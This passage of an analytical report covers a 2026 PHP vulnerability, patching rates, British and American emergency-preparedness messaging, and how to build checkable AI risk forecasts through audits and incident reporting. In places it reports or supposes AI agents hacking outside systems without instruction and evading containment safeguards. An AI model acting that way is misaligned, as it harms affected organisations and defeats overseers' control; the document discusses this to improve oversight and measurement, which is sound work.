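Censys, a firm that scans the internet, counted how many services still ran vulnerable versions. By the morning of 26 October, owners had fixed 9.9 million and left 32.4 million vulnerable, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. They had fixed only 346,000 in the 24 hours before that count, down from about 4.3 million a day on 22 and 23 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Most of those 24 hours fell on a Sunday, but the average for the next four days was still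 only about 625,000 a day, judging by the count for 30 October in Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Many owners could not easily do what the agencies asked. Of the 43 million services that disclosed their version, about 24 million ran PHP 8.1 or older. PHP's developers offered no ready-made update for these, only source code that a skilled administrator could build into three of the old versions. Owners of the other 19.8 million services had fixed about 11 million of them, or 56%, within five days. That is a much better response than the overall figures suggest, though people who run recent software probably update it faster anyway.

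The counts probably overstate the danger, because some suppliers of the Linux operating system fix PHP without changing the version number, and Censys would still have counted those services as vulnerable. The counts also leave out more than half of all PHP services, which don't show their version.

The accountants EY Austria and the firm risikomonitor.com identified European sites that were still vulnerable a week after the fix and checked them again a few days later. By then owners had fixed 18% of those in Austria, which was also the European average, according to Heute's *Tausende Websites in Österreich mit großen PHP-Lücken* (2026). The figure was 5.8% in Germany and about 38–40% in Lithuania, Cyprus and Malta. Owners in all these countries could install the same fix, so the wording of the warning is unlikely to explain such a gap. The gap may depend more on how many sites have a hosting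 company that installs updates for them.

The worst forecast had not come true by early November. On the day the fix came out, the security researcher Costin Raiu predicted that attackers would break into every unprotected server, according to AsiaOne. Two weeks later, investigators had confirmed breaches of 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, but no mass compromise. The security firm Kaspersky thought the flaws were hard to exploit on a large scale because attackers had to adapt each attack to the server's settings. In one operation it examined, the attackers had found about 19,000 devices and chosen 240 as targets.

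Patching can't be the whole explanation, since about 29 million services were still vulnerable. Unlike Y2K, the PHP episode had a large group of owners who did nothing and whose systems could be counted. But two weeks is a short time, and an intruder who wants to steal data has good reason to stay hidden.

On 17 November, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, described PHP as an old vulnerability that people had successfully patched across systems globally, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Censys's figures from earlier that month make this very unlikely to be true of the internet as a whole, though Clayton may have been thinking of government systems.

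### Three days of food and water

Britain published its household advice on 22 October, the day after the shutdowns. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) asked people to prepare for three days of disruption and to join the Priority Services Register, which helps utilities identify customers who need extra support. The full checklist included bottled water, food that keeps, hand sanitiser, a torch, a radio and some cash. Much of this advice had been on a government website since May 2024, but "Be Ready", a three-year campaign to get people to follow it, was new.

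In its announcement, the Cabinet Office gave storms and wildfires as the reasons to prepare and did not mention AI or hacking. The same day, the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said people should prepare for supply disruption caused by "hostile state actors or terrorists". Households would need much the same supplies in either case, but could reasonably have wondered which danger the government had in mind.

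The campaign was due to start earlier in the year, under Keir Starmer. His successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, delayed it because of concerns that it would look like an overly pessimistic start, according to *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. When the campaign started, the government put the advice on a website and sent Parliament a written statement, but it had not scheduled any minister to speak about the launch that week. Streeting mentioned the imminent launch only because journalists asked him about preparedness.

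PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over "Lacklustre" National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026) reported that the launch had disappointed some people, but an audience member on the BBC's Question Time accused Streeting of "scaremongering". Streeting said he wanted people to be "alert but not alarmed". The week before, Jim Bligh of the British Retail Consortium had warned MPs that telling people to buy a particular product could easily set off panic buying.

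Shoppers did buy more. The research firm Worldpanel compared the ten days to 2 November with the same period in 2025, and London Loves Business reported the figures:

| Product | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottled water | £13.6 million | £22.8 million | 67% |
| Tinned and jarred goods | £58.2 million | £79.5 million | 37% |
| Hand sanitiser | £497,000 | £908,000 | 83% |

These sales figures are in pounds sterling, so higher prices account for part of the rise. An extra 400,000 people a day bought tinned meat, but the average purchase stayed at about 500 grams. Worldpanel's Fraser McKevitt concluded that "this wasn't panic buying", according to London Loves Business.

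McKevitt was probably right, but small purchases are not enough to prove it. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found that the surge of March 2020, which emptied many supermarket shelves, also came mainly from more households buying a little extra. But that surge was much broader. London Loves Business' *'What if the taps ran dry?'* reports that supermarket spending rose by 49% in the busiest week of that month. In 2026, the large increases were in a few products. Some shops ran out of particular items, and the electronics chain Maplin sold all its wind-up radios.

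The extra spending was also small compared with the cost of following the advice. Shoppers spent about £30.5 million more on water and tins than a year earlier. Verdant, a think tank, estimated that a three-day supply for one adult cost about £12 at the cheapest prices and nearly £20 at typical prices. The extra money would have bought complete supplies for about 1.5 million to 2.5 million adults, in a country with more than 50 million. Many people presumably bought part of a supply or already had some at home.

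In a survey for Barclays, 44% of people said they had enough food and drinking water for three days, and another 22% had enough food but not enough water. According to The Journal's *Do you have a stockpile in case of emergencies?*, YouGov found that three in ten people in Britain kept an emergency stockpile and almost a quarter had bought supplies for one in the past month. The Barclays figure may be higher because a household can have three days' food in the cupboard without thinking of it as a stockpile. Both surveys came after the launch, so they don't measure how many people were prepared before it.

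### Did the campaign cause the shopping?

The timing makes it hard to tell whether someone who bought water on 24 October was responding to the checklist or to the news. Governments had taken websites offline the day before the launch. *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages* (Ma, 2026) reports that October also brought so many cyber attacks on companies and institutions that people called it "Black October".

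American purchases give some reason to attribute the buying to the news. Shoppers in the United States also began buying many more emergency products in late October, according to Antena 3's *Economia Apocalipsei*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report. Britain's campaign wasn't aimed at them, though Ma thinks it added to their unease. But Americans also had a local reason to stock up, because in late October the Pentagon publicised a plan for its main bases to survive 90 days without outside help.

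Hand sanitiser, which had the largest percentage rise, is the strongest evidence of the campaign's influence. It was on the government's list, but few people worried about hackers would think of it first. McKevitt also said the growth came from items on the checklist. The campaign probably caused a good part of the rise, but nobody can say exactly how much. The effect would have been easier to measure if the government had launched the campaign in a quieter month, as planned.

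### People who could not afford to prepare

Fear-appeal research suggests that warnings work better when people can take the recommended step, and about one in nine British households may not be able to take this one. Verdant estimated that 3.1 million households, home to 6.4 million people, lack the income and savings for even a basic reserve, according to London Loves Business' *'Bordering on irresponsible' as government accused of abandoning millions*.

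More than 180 academics, farmers and others signed an open letter saying that 29% of people could not afford a three-day food reserve. That figure came from a survey of 10,791 people, according to Sözcü's *Hanelere yapılan 72 saatlik acil çağrı engele takıldı*. The survey also found that 25% worried about food going out of date, 23% did not know how to prepare, and 18% lacked storage space. In a YouGov poll of more than 1,000 parents, 29% said they would find it hard to afford to follow the stockpiling advice, rising to 45% in households with incomes under £25,000. LBC's *Many families to find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds* reports that a parents' climate group commissioned the poll.

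Verdant's lower figure comes from an estimate of what households have, while the surveys asked people about their own situation. Someone with £20 to spare may still feel unable to spend it on food for an emergency that might never come. Lacking money and feeling unable to spend it are both real obstacles, but they need different solutions. A one-off payment to the 3.1 million households would help the first group directly and cost about £70 million. The second group might respond to cheaper suggestions, such as filling clean bottles from the tap.

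The security minister, Dan Jarvis, answered this objection by saying that "those who can follow this advice should", because emergency services could then concentrate on people who needed more help. That argument is sound for a short power cut in one county, but in a national emergency the services might not be able to reach three million households in three days. Critics such as Verdant's director, James Meadway, wanted the state to consider keeping reserves of essential goods again, as Britain did until the early 1990s.

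### "Not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack"

The American outages began on 12 November, when Microsoft's email and other office services failed for nearly 24 hours. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026). JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had faults on 16 November, as did Apple on 17 November, when the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) also went down.

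Officials reassured the public, with varying degrees of confidence. On 16 November Vice President JD Vance said that friends had asked him whether to stock up on food and water. His answer was no, but he added that "you have to be prepared for everything", according to Jones (2026), in *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day*. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the failures "completely unrelated", as WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* reports. President Trump said, "It's fine," and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98% certain that hackers were not involved.

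Clayton gave the fullest account to the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November. He said that, based on what officials knew that day and after a great deal of diligence, the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. "They are not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack," he added, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). He also accepted that the timing should raise questions. His account was better than Rubio's because he explained how officials had reached their view and left room for new evidence.

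Two officials at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, told the Washington Post that they had trouble accepting the outages as a coincidence, and one had taken out extra cash. "This is scary, and there is no leadership," one of the two said. Neither claimed to have seen signs of an attack, so their doubts are weak evidence about the cause. But they suggest that the government communicated poorly, since it had not convinced even officials at the agency that would have to help the public in an emergency.

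Stuart Madnick, a professor at MIT, called the outages "a highly unlikely sequence of events". How unlikely they were depends on how often such outages happen, and people forget the many ordinary weeks in which a cluster could have occurred. If failures big enough to make national news occur at random, once a week on average, the chance of six or more in a particular week is only 0.06%, but about 3% of years would contain such a week. At an average of two failures a week, 58% of years would.

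A count by CISA supports the idea that the week was less unusual than it seemed. Rob Karas, a CISA official, said his team found outages up only "a little bit" that week compared with the previous 52 weeks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). A count of outages is a poor measure of their size, though, and Karas acknowledged that the Microsoft and air traffic failures were big events. Alarmed people also counted doubtful cases. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* found that four of the 13 faults on one widely shared list rested only on customer complaints. Two of the banks concerned said their systems had run normally.

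Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, doubted that China had attacked the NSA. He argued that Chinese hackers who got into its network would either destroy it or stay quiet, and that a brief, messy outage looked much more like a failed update. "AI based cyberattacks are happening, but this ain't that," he said, according to ACS's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*.

### What Americans believed and bought

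In a Rasmussen Reports poll of 1,050 likely voters, mostly taken just after Clayton testified, 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyber attack, 28% thought they were a coincidence, and 26% were not sure (*Tech Troubles*). Officials had not persuaded most people, but the reassurance may have persuaded some, since Rasmussen did not publish an earlier figure for comparison. The official explanation also fits awkwardly into these categories, because a voter who thought that many organisations had broken their systems by updating them in a hurry would not call that an attack and might not call it a coincidence either.

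Between 20 and 23 November, YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about major cyber attacks. People could believe Clayton and still be worried, since there were real attacks in the news. On 20 November CNN reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its national crime database, and the White House had removed its cyber director the day before.

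Shoppers had begun stocking up before officials tried to calm them. Card spending at specialist emergency brands between 12 and 17 November was about 400% higher than a year earlier. Survival Frog, a survival equipment retailer, reported a 450% rise in sales from 27 October to 16 November compared with the preceding weeks, according to Black Enterprise's *Americans Stockpile Emergency Supplies Amid Wave Of Tech Outages* (2026). Nearly all of this buying came before Clayton's interviews on 17 November, so it can't show that his reassurance failed. The percentages are also much larger than Britain's because they describe small specialist firms. Costco's sales are more useful evidence because so many ordinary households shop there. The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* reports that Costco had sold most of its expensive generators online by 15 November.

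False rumours probably contributed. From late October, social media posts predicted a national blackout, and someone circulated a manipulated video of Trump announcing one. By bad luck, the government had scheduled a test of its emergency alert system for 17 November, the day the NSA's network failed.

Al-Aqidi argues in *America's outages expose a crisis of trust* that rumours have an advantage over official statements in such a week. A warning to stock up gives people something to do at once, while a statement about an investigation leaves them waiting. The column is opinion and doesn't test this claim, but the claim fits the fear-appeal research. Officials could have said that they saw no attack and that a few days' food and some cash were sensible at any time. Vance came closest, but he first told people not to stock up and then told them to be prepared.

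### Did AI cause the outages?

AI had a fairly clear, indirect part in one outage. It has no established part in the others.

| Outage | Cause given | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A software bug dating from July, among other factors | None established |
| Air traffic, 13 November | A flood of data overwhelmed network equipment during maintenance | None established |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | None established |
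| United Airlines, 16 November | Equipment fault | None established |
| NSA, 17 November | System did not restart properly after a PHP fix | AI helped find the flaws |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | None established |

Clayton himself linked the NSA's outage to the fix, and several unnamed sources confirmed the link to CBS News. The NSA had told everyone else on 21 October to install the fix immediately, so its own outage shows a drawback of that advice. The agency publicly blamed "scheduled routine maintenance", which may have been true in a narrow sense but left out the urgent reason for the work.

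A broader theory is that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI caused other outages too. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, said the evidence so far supported this. Two unnamed people told Nextgov that most of the outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching. Mullin said an industry contact, whom he didn't name, had suggested that AI tools might have overwhelmed older systems. The patching theory is plausible, but it doesn't fit the air traffic failure, which involved hardware, and none of the companies in the table has confirmed it.

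If the theory is right, Rubio was wrong to call the outages completely unrelated, because they had a shared cause, though not a shared attacker. It would also mean that Americans should expect more outages, and Clayton and Mullin did say that more updates or outages were coming. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December. Their review would have been a form of independent verification, which the public had lacked until then.

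### A British warning and an American refusal

In an October speech about incidents involving AI agents, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned the OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website and said it seemed "likely, if not inevitable, that our own cyber defences will be breached". LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that he also spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence".

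This forecast can hardly fail, because Narayan gave no date and criminals and foreign states already breach British organisations every year. It is also imprecise, since "likely" and "inevitable" are very different probabilities. If he meant that an AI agent would break into a government system without being told to, the forecast would be bold and useful, but he did not say so. He promised to explore stronger protection for hospitals and utilities, but suggested nothing for households to do.

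President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, even as leading executives urged caution, the Associated Press reported. His administration wants companies to regulate themselves. He called the outages "fine", referring to computer failures rather than AI, but members of both parties thought he was telling the public too little. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rick Scott all called for briefings, according to *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026).

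Some of the strongest arguments against self-regulation came from AI companies. Anthropic told a committee of British MPs that industry alone should not govern a technology moving this fast, and OpenAI told the committee that democratic governments must determine the rules. Brad Smith of Microsoft complained that AI was less regulated than milk. Companies may have commercial reasons to ask for rules, since smaller rivals can find them harder to meet, but they could still be right that a voluntary system is not enough.

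Narayan's critics wanted him to go further. The Liberal Democrats said the government had "failed to rise to the occasion" and called for an immediate pause on superintelligent AI while countries negotiated a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons. Britain could not impose such a pause on American companies. The White House had even denied Britain the access its scientists need to test the newest American models, until Narayan lobbied against the ban.

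## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI, and how should its forecasts be made?

Y2K is a good guide to repairing the software flaws that AI discovers, because owners again have to install known fixes in old systems. Nobody has a proven fix for the danger that people will lose control of an advanced AI system, so Y2K is a poor guide to that problem. Officials could still make forecasts that outsiders can check about both dangers. They would have to list the systems in advance, let inspectors examine a random sample, and collect reports of incidents and near misses.

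### What people take from Y2K

Some people cite Y2K to argue that the danger from AI is exaggerated. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the bug was real but says fear set off a spending frenzy, and that corporations now make money from anxiety about AI. The conservative site WorldNetDaily made the same comparison in a headline, *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026). Profiteering is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that a danger is small, since by Willies's own account people profited from Y2K even though the bug was real.

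*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of its examples is a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine. But a list of only failed warnings doesn't show how often warnings come true, and anyone could make an equally one-sided list of failed reassurances, such as the British government's assurances that beef was safe.

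Some forecasters give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. If nothing happens, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, they can claim to have been "90 percent right". That is true, but a quiet decade would be only weak evidence for a sceptic who had put the chance at 0.1%, because the sceptic would have given that outcome only about 1.1 times the probability that the other forecasters did. Mueller also quotes, with approval, a newspaper editorial saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but people would have to take a warning seriously before making that decision.

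Others see Y2K as a success to copy. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on a forum about AI risk, praises the international effort and expresses hope that work on AI will go the same way. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, the columnist Peggy Noonan wanted people to focus "as if this is Y2K, only real", which suggests she thought the original crisis was not real. People still dispute how much the Y2K repairs prevented. Even if they prevented a great deal, Y2K was unusually easy to coordinate. According to the forum post and its comments, a repaired system stayed repaired, the work had an end date, and owners could see what would happen by changing a clock. A company could also make a single investment whenever it chose over several years. Governments that cooperated under those conditions might not cooperate without them.

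Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, thinks the two cases have little in common. Y2K had a deadline, while the danger from AI always seems to be five years away. Nobody wanted two-digit dates to break banking software, but millions of people are deliberately making AI more powerful. Programmers also knew how to repair the dates, but they have no patch for an AI that pursues the wrong goals. These are strong objections to treating Y2K as a guide to AI in general, but they are much weaker for software flaws, which nobody wants and programmers usually know how to fix.

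In *New Initials, Old Issues*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) grants that Y2K cannot reveal whether AI will end the world, and draws a more modest comparison from how people came to rely on two-digit years. A 1968 US federal standard specified six-digit dates, with two digits for the year. In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about the practice, nearly 29 years before it caused trouble. Loeb suggests watching where banks, telephone companies and energy firms are now building in AI to save money, because even people who refuse to use AI may come to rely on it.

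One practical step would be to keep a register of those uses from the start. In *Y2K: The Problem That Was Real* (2026), a former programmer at British Columbia's health ministry recalls that the date fault was obvious in about 1983, when managers chose not to worry about it. The programmer adds that large organisations often had no complete list of their systems when they had to repair them.

Households can learn from Y2K. In *Doomsday Readiness* (Skinner, 2026), James Kendra, who directs the Disaster Research Center, said that Y2K had "sparked a lot of thinking about preparedness" and that the American outages of November 2026 should do the same. He thinks the officially recommended three days of supplies is not enough.

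### Two dangers, compared with Y2K

| Feature | Y2K | Software flaws found by AI | Loss of control over an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 1 January 2000 | None; the race starts when someone finds each flaw | None |
| Known fix | Yes | Usually, once developers write a patch | No proven fix |
| Adversaries | None | Criminals and hostile states | Possibly the AI system itself |
| Acts on its own | No | The flaw doesn't, but an attacker's AI might | Yes |
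| Who gains by carrying on | Owners who put off the expense | Owners who put off the expense | Developers who sell more capable systems |
| Can officials count readiness? | Mostly | Mostly | Only in part |

Like the Y2K bug, software flaws found by AI can sit in old code. The security researcher Niels Provos was a doctoral student in 1998 when he wrote the faulty OpenBSD code that Anthropic's Mythos model later found. "Who knows then the last time a human even looked at it," he told a reporter, according to Hindustan Times. Organisations have also become more reliant on such code. Thomas (2017) argued that the risk of catastrophic computer failure was already much higher than in 1999.

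System owners also face the same kind of work as they did before Y2K. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, called the release of Mythos a Y2K-level moment. The main difficulty, he argues in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026), is that even after developers repair the code, tens of thousands of organisations can remain exposed because they install patches slowly or don't know what software they run. American officials recognised this in the 1990s, when they counted a repaired system as ready only after an agency had put it into use.

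Y2K had a single known deadline, but today's software flaws do not. In *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026), the technologist Anil Dash writes that everyone must again update at once, but without knowing which systems have the problem or "what date the new millennium starts". In practice, each flaw must be fixed before attackers learn to use it. That now takes them hours or days, Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP for *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). Quarterly progress reports, which American agencies used for Y2K, would be far too slow.

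Y2K repairers also worked through a shrinking stock of faults, whereas new flaws keep arriving. By a standard result in queueing theory, the average number of flaws open at once equals the number arriving per week multiplied by the average number of weeks each stays open. A firm that receives three urgent patches a week and takes four weeks to install each one has about 12 open at any time. If 12 arrive each week, it must install each one within a week on average to keep the number open at 12. If the recent rises in reports and repair times at HackerOne both persisted, about 2.5 times as many reports would be open at once (1.76 × 230 ÷ 160), although some of those reports are false or trivial.

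An opinion article in The Cipher Brief is more pessimistic. It argues that a response that would work today will be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two, assuming that attackers' abilities double every four months and defenders do not improve. Some evidence also suggests that the danger is smaller than the number of open flaws implies. Daniel said that attackers have historically used only 5 or 6% of flaws, and he saw no sign of that share rising. Mogull notes that Mythos found many flaws in the core of the Linux operating system but, after several thousand scans, could not use any of them to break in remotely, because Linux has other layers of defence.

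Loss of control has much less in common with Y2K. A factory could set its clocks forward and see what failed. A developer can test an AI model, but the model might behave differently outside the test. A more capable successor might get around safeguards that worked on the old one, whereas Y2K bugs did not adapt to repairs. Developers also keep replacing the systems they are trying to make safe, because they earn money from better ones.

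The profit motive can distort warnings as well as development. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, repeats a rumour from Capitol Hill that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were clever marketing. He doesn't know whether the warnings are true, and says that nobody could have proved or refuted them beforehand. A frightening claim can advertise a model's power, but it can also invite regulation, so it is hard to guess whether a developer would exaggerate or understate the danger. Outside testing is a better way to assess such warnings than guessing at the developer's motives.

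Inspectors could count some precautions against loss of control. Thallam argues that badly built test environments, not models outsmarting their developers, caused the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that following years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. If he is right, inspectors could measure what share of each developer's test environments meet those standards. This would measure each developer's readiness to contain today's models, but not whether a well-built environment could contain a much more capable one.

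### Building a forecast that people can check

An official AI preparedness forecast would need six parts:

1. **Named systems.** Officials fix the list before counting, so that nobody can raise the readiness rate by reclassifying systems.
2. **A date.** "By 1 June 2027" leaves no room for the argument that "within two years" invites.
3. **A probability.** "An 80% chance" is something a reader can compare with the outcome, unlike "a real prospect".
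4. **Independent checks.** Inspectors who don't answer to the owners examine a random sample.
5. **Published revisions.** Officials keep the old figure on view beside the new one and explain the change.
6. **A later score.** Someone outside the agency compares every version with what happened.

Naming systems is difficult. Theresa Payton, the former White House technology chief, said that organisations may no longer fully understand how the parts of their older systems interact (Matthews, 2026, *US has cyber attack time bomb, says ex-White House chief*). The list should therefore include whole services, such as benefit payments, as well as individual computers.

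Because new flaws keep appearing, officials should also forecast how quickly organisations will fix them. The Cipher Brief article recommends measuring how long each organisation takes from identifying a necessary change to putting it into use. A government could then forecast, for example, a 70% chance that by the end of the year the typical hospital will install urgent patches within five days.

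Forecasts should include the harm that patches do. Daniel described a company weighing a 1% chance that a patch will break something against an attack that could cost $50 million. If the breakage would cost $5 million (an invented figure), the expected cost of patching in a hurry is $50,000, which is worthwhile if the patch lowers the chance of an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. But if 10,000 organisations take the same advice, about 100 of them will break something. Officials who tell everyone to patch immediately should say that they expect outages, so that people are less likely to mistake them for an attack.

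For loss of control, officials could forecast smaller events instead of a catastrophe. They might publish the chance that, by 31 December 2027, an AI agent will break into an outside organisation's computers without being told to, and a regulator will confirm it. OpenAI's agents have already done something like this, so the event has a real chance of happening, and scoring the forecast would be informative.

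### Checking a claim that 95% are ready

Suppose a government lists 10,000 systems in hospitals and water companies that need the same patch. On 1 March, officials forecast an 80% chance that owners will have patched at least 90% of them by 1 June. A month later, operators report they have already patched 95%. Auditors then inspect 200 systems chosen at random and find the patch on 150.

- Estimated share patched: 150 ÷ 200 = 75%
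- Standard error: √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points
- 95% interval: 75% ± (1.96 × 3.1%), or about 69% to 81%

If auditors repeated this procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true share. Bad luck can't explain the gap between 75% and 95%, because if the operators were right, the auditors would have expected to find about 190 patched systems and would very rarely have found fewer than 180.

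The operators' figure implies 500 unpatched systems, while the audit implies about 2,500 (probably between 1,900 and 3,100). If attackers break into one unpatched system in ten, officials should expect about 250 break-ins instead of 50.

After the audit, an official should say that operators report 95% of systems are patched but inspections suggest about 75%, and that around 2,500 systems are probably still open to attack. With only the operators' report, the official might have announced that nearly every system was safe. The official should also tell owners to check that the patch is actually running, and by what date, and tell the public which services might be interrupted and when the next audit is due.

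The audit also shows how reliable the operators' reports are. If they had reported the usual 95% of the sample, or 190 systems, as fixed, at least 40 of those reports were wrong. Inspectors can ask the owners of those systems why. Staff may have installed the patch but never restarted the machine, a mistake officials could correct with one clear sentence of advice.

Officials would then revise their forecast. Say they cut the chance of reaching 90% by 1 June from 80% to 30%, and 172 of 200 systems in the June audit are patched, or 86%. That is below the target, so the March forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the revised one gets 0.09. But the interval around 86% runs from about 81% to 91%, so the true share might have reached 90%. To prevent an argument, officials should state in March that the audit's central estimate will decide the result.

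The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Owners who refuse an inspection can distort the estimate more. Suppose 40 of the 200 refuse, and auditors find the patch on 150 of the other 160. That is 94%, close to what the operators reported, but the true share among all 200 could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Auditors therefore need a legal right to inspect. They also need separate samples for hospitals and water companies if officials want precise estimates for either.

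### Learning from incidents and near misses

A patch audit measures readiness, but forecasters also need to know how often things go wrong. Catastrophes are too rare to estimate this from. Near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common. For example, the operators at Three Mile Island could have learned from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 if anyone had passed the lesson on.

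People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is could make competing forecasts about smaller events. A sceptic might expect regulators to confirm five break-ins by uncontrolled AI agents in 2027, and a more worried forecaster might expect 50. If regulators confirmed 40, the sceptic would have to explain a large error after only one year. The worried forecaster could still be wrong about extinction, so both should state in advance how much the smaller events would change their views on that risk.

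Reports are most useful if they record which safeguards failed and which one stopped the event. Suppose developers report 200 cases in which an AI agent exceeded its instructions. The isolated test environment contained 180 of them, and staff caught 18 of the other 20, so each safeguard failed about one time in ten. If agents exceed their instructions 1,000 times the next year and the safeguards work as well as before, about ten cases should reach an outside system. If 40 do, the safeguards are getting weaker or the agents are getting better at evading them. A single agent might also be good at defeating both safeguards. Their failures would then be common-cause failures, and the forecast of ten would be too low.

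A rise in reports can mislead, because developers may be running more agents or reporting more faithfully. Regulators would need to know how many hours agents were used, because 40 incidents in 10 million hours is a higher rate than 60 in 30 million. They could estimate the missing reports by inspecting a random sample of developers' logs. If inspectors found 30 incidents and developers had reported only 20 of them, about a third were going unreported. An official count of 60 would then suggest a true total of about 90.

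Thallam writes that Congress could plausibly institute an incident-reporting regime. Existing rules in California, New York and the European Union mostly require developers to report serious incidents, so many near misses may never reach a regulator.

### Objections to reporting

Reporting takes money and time, and some maintainers of important software have little of either. Dash writes that volunteers on open-source projects already have to sift through large numbers of poor AI-generated submissions. A reporting duty should therefore fall on the largest AI developers and the operators of essential services. Audits cost less than they might seem to, because their precision depends on the number of systems inspected and hardly at all on the total number. Inspecting 200 systems gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, whether there are 10,000 systems or a million. Reducing it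 to three points would take 800 inspections.

Companies and security agencies will also want to keep their failures secret. Inspectors could see the details and publish only totals for each sector. That would protect trade secrets, but patients could not tell whether their own hospital was ready. Britain's Y2K ratings had the same weakness. A reasonable compromise is to name any organisation that is still unready after a published deadline.

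Lawyers may advise companies to report as little as possible. Fear of lawsuits led some firms to understate even their Y2K readiness, and reporting a near miss is legally riskier than reporting good news. Legislators could bar courts from using a near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, and could penalize companies that hide near misses. This protection would be harder to justify when someone has been harmed, because the report may be the victim's best evidence.

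Publishing weaknesses could also help attackers. GAO left the names of outdated federal systems out of a report for this reason, according to WLRN's *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026), but in the same interview GAO's Dave Hinchman named one of them, the IRS's master file of individual taxpayers, which dates from 1970. Knowing that a system is old helps an attacker much less than knowing which flaw is still open. Attackers can also scan the public internet for vulnerable software, as security firms do, so keeping sector totals secret would protect very little.

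The objection is much stronger for internal networks and for flaws without a patch. Operators could report those in confidence, and regulators could warn the owners of similar systems privately and publish the details after most had installed a fix. But a regulator that held a list of every unfixed flaw would attract hackers. Regulators should ask for a description of what happened and which safeguard failed, and leave the working attack code with the people repairing the flaw.
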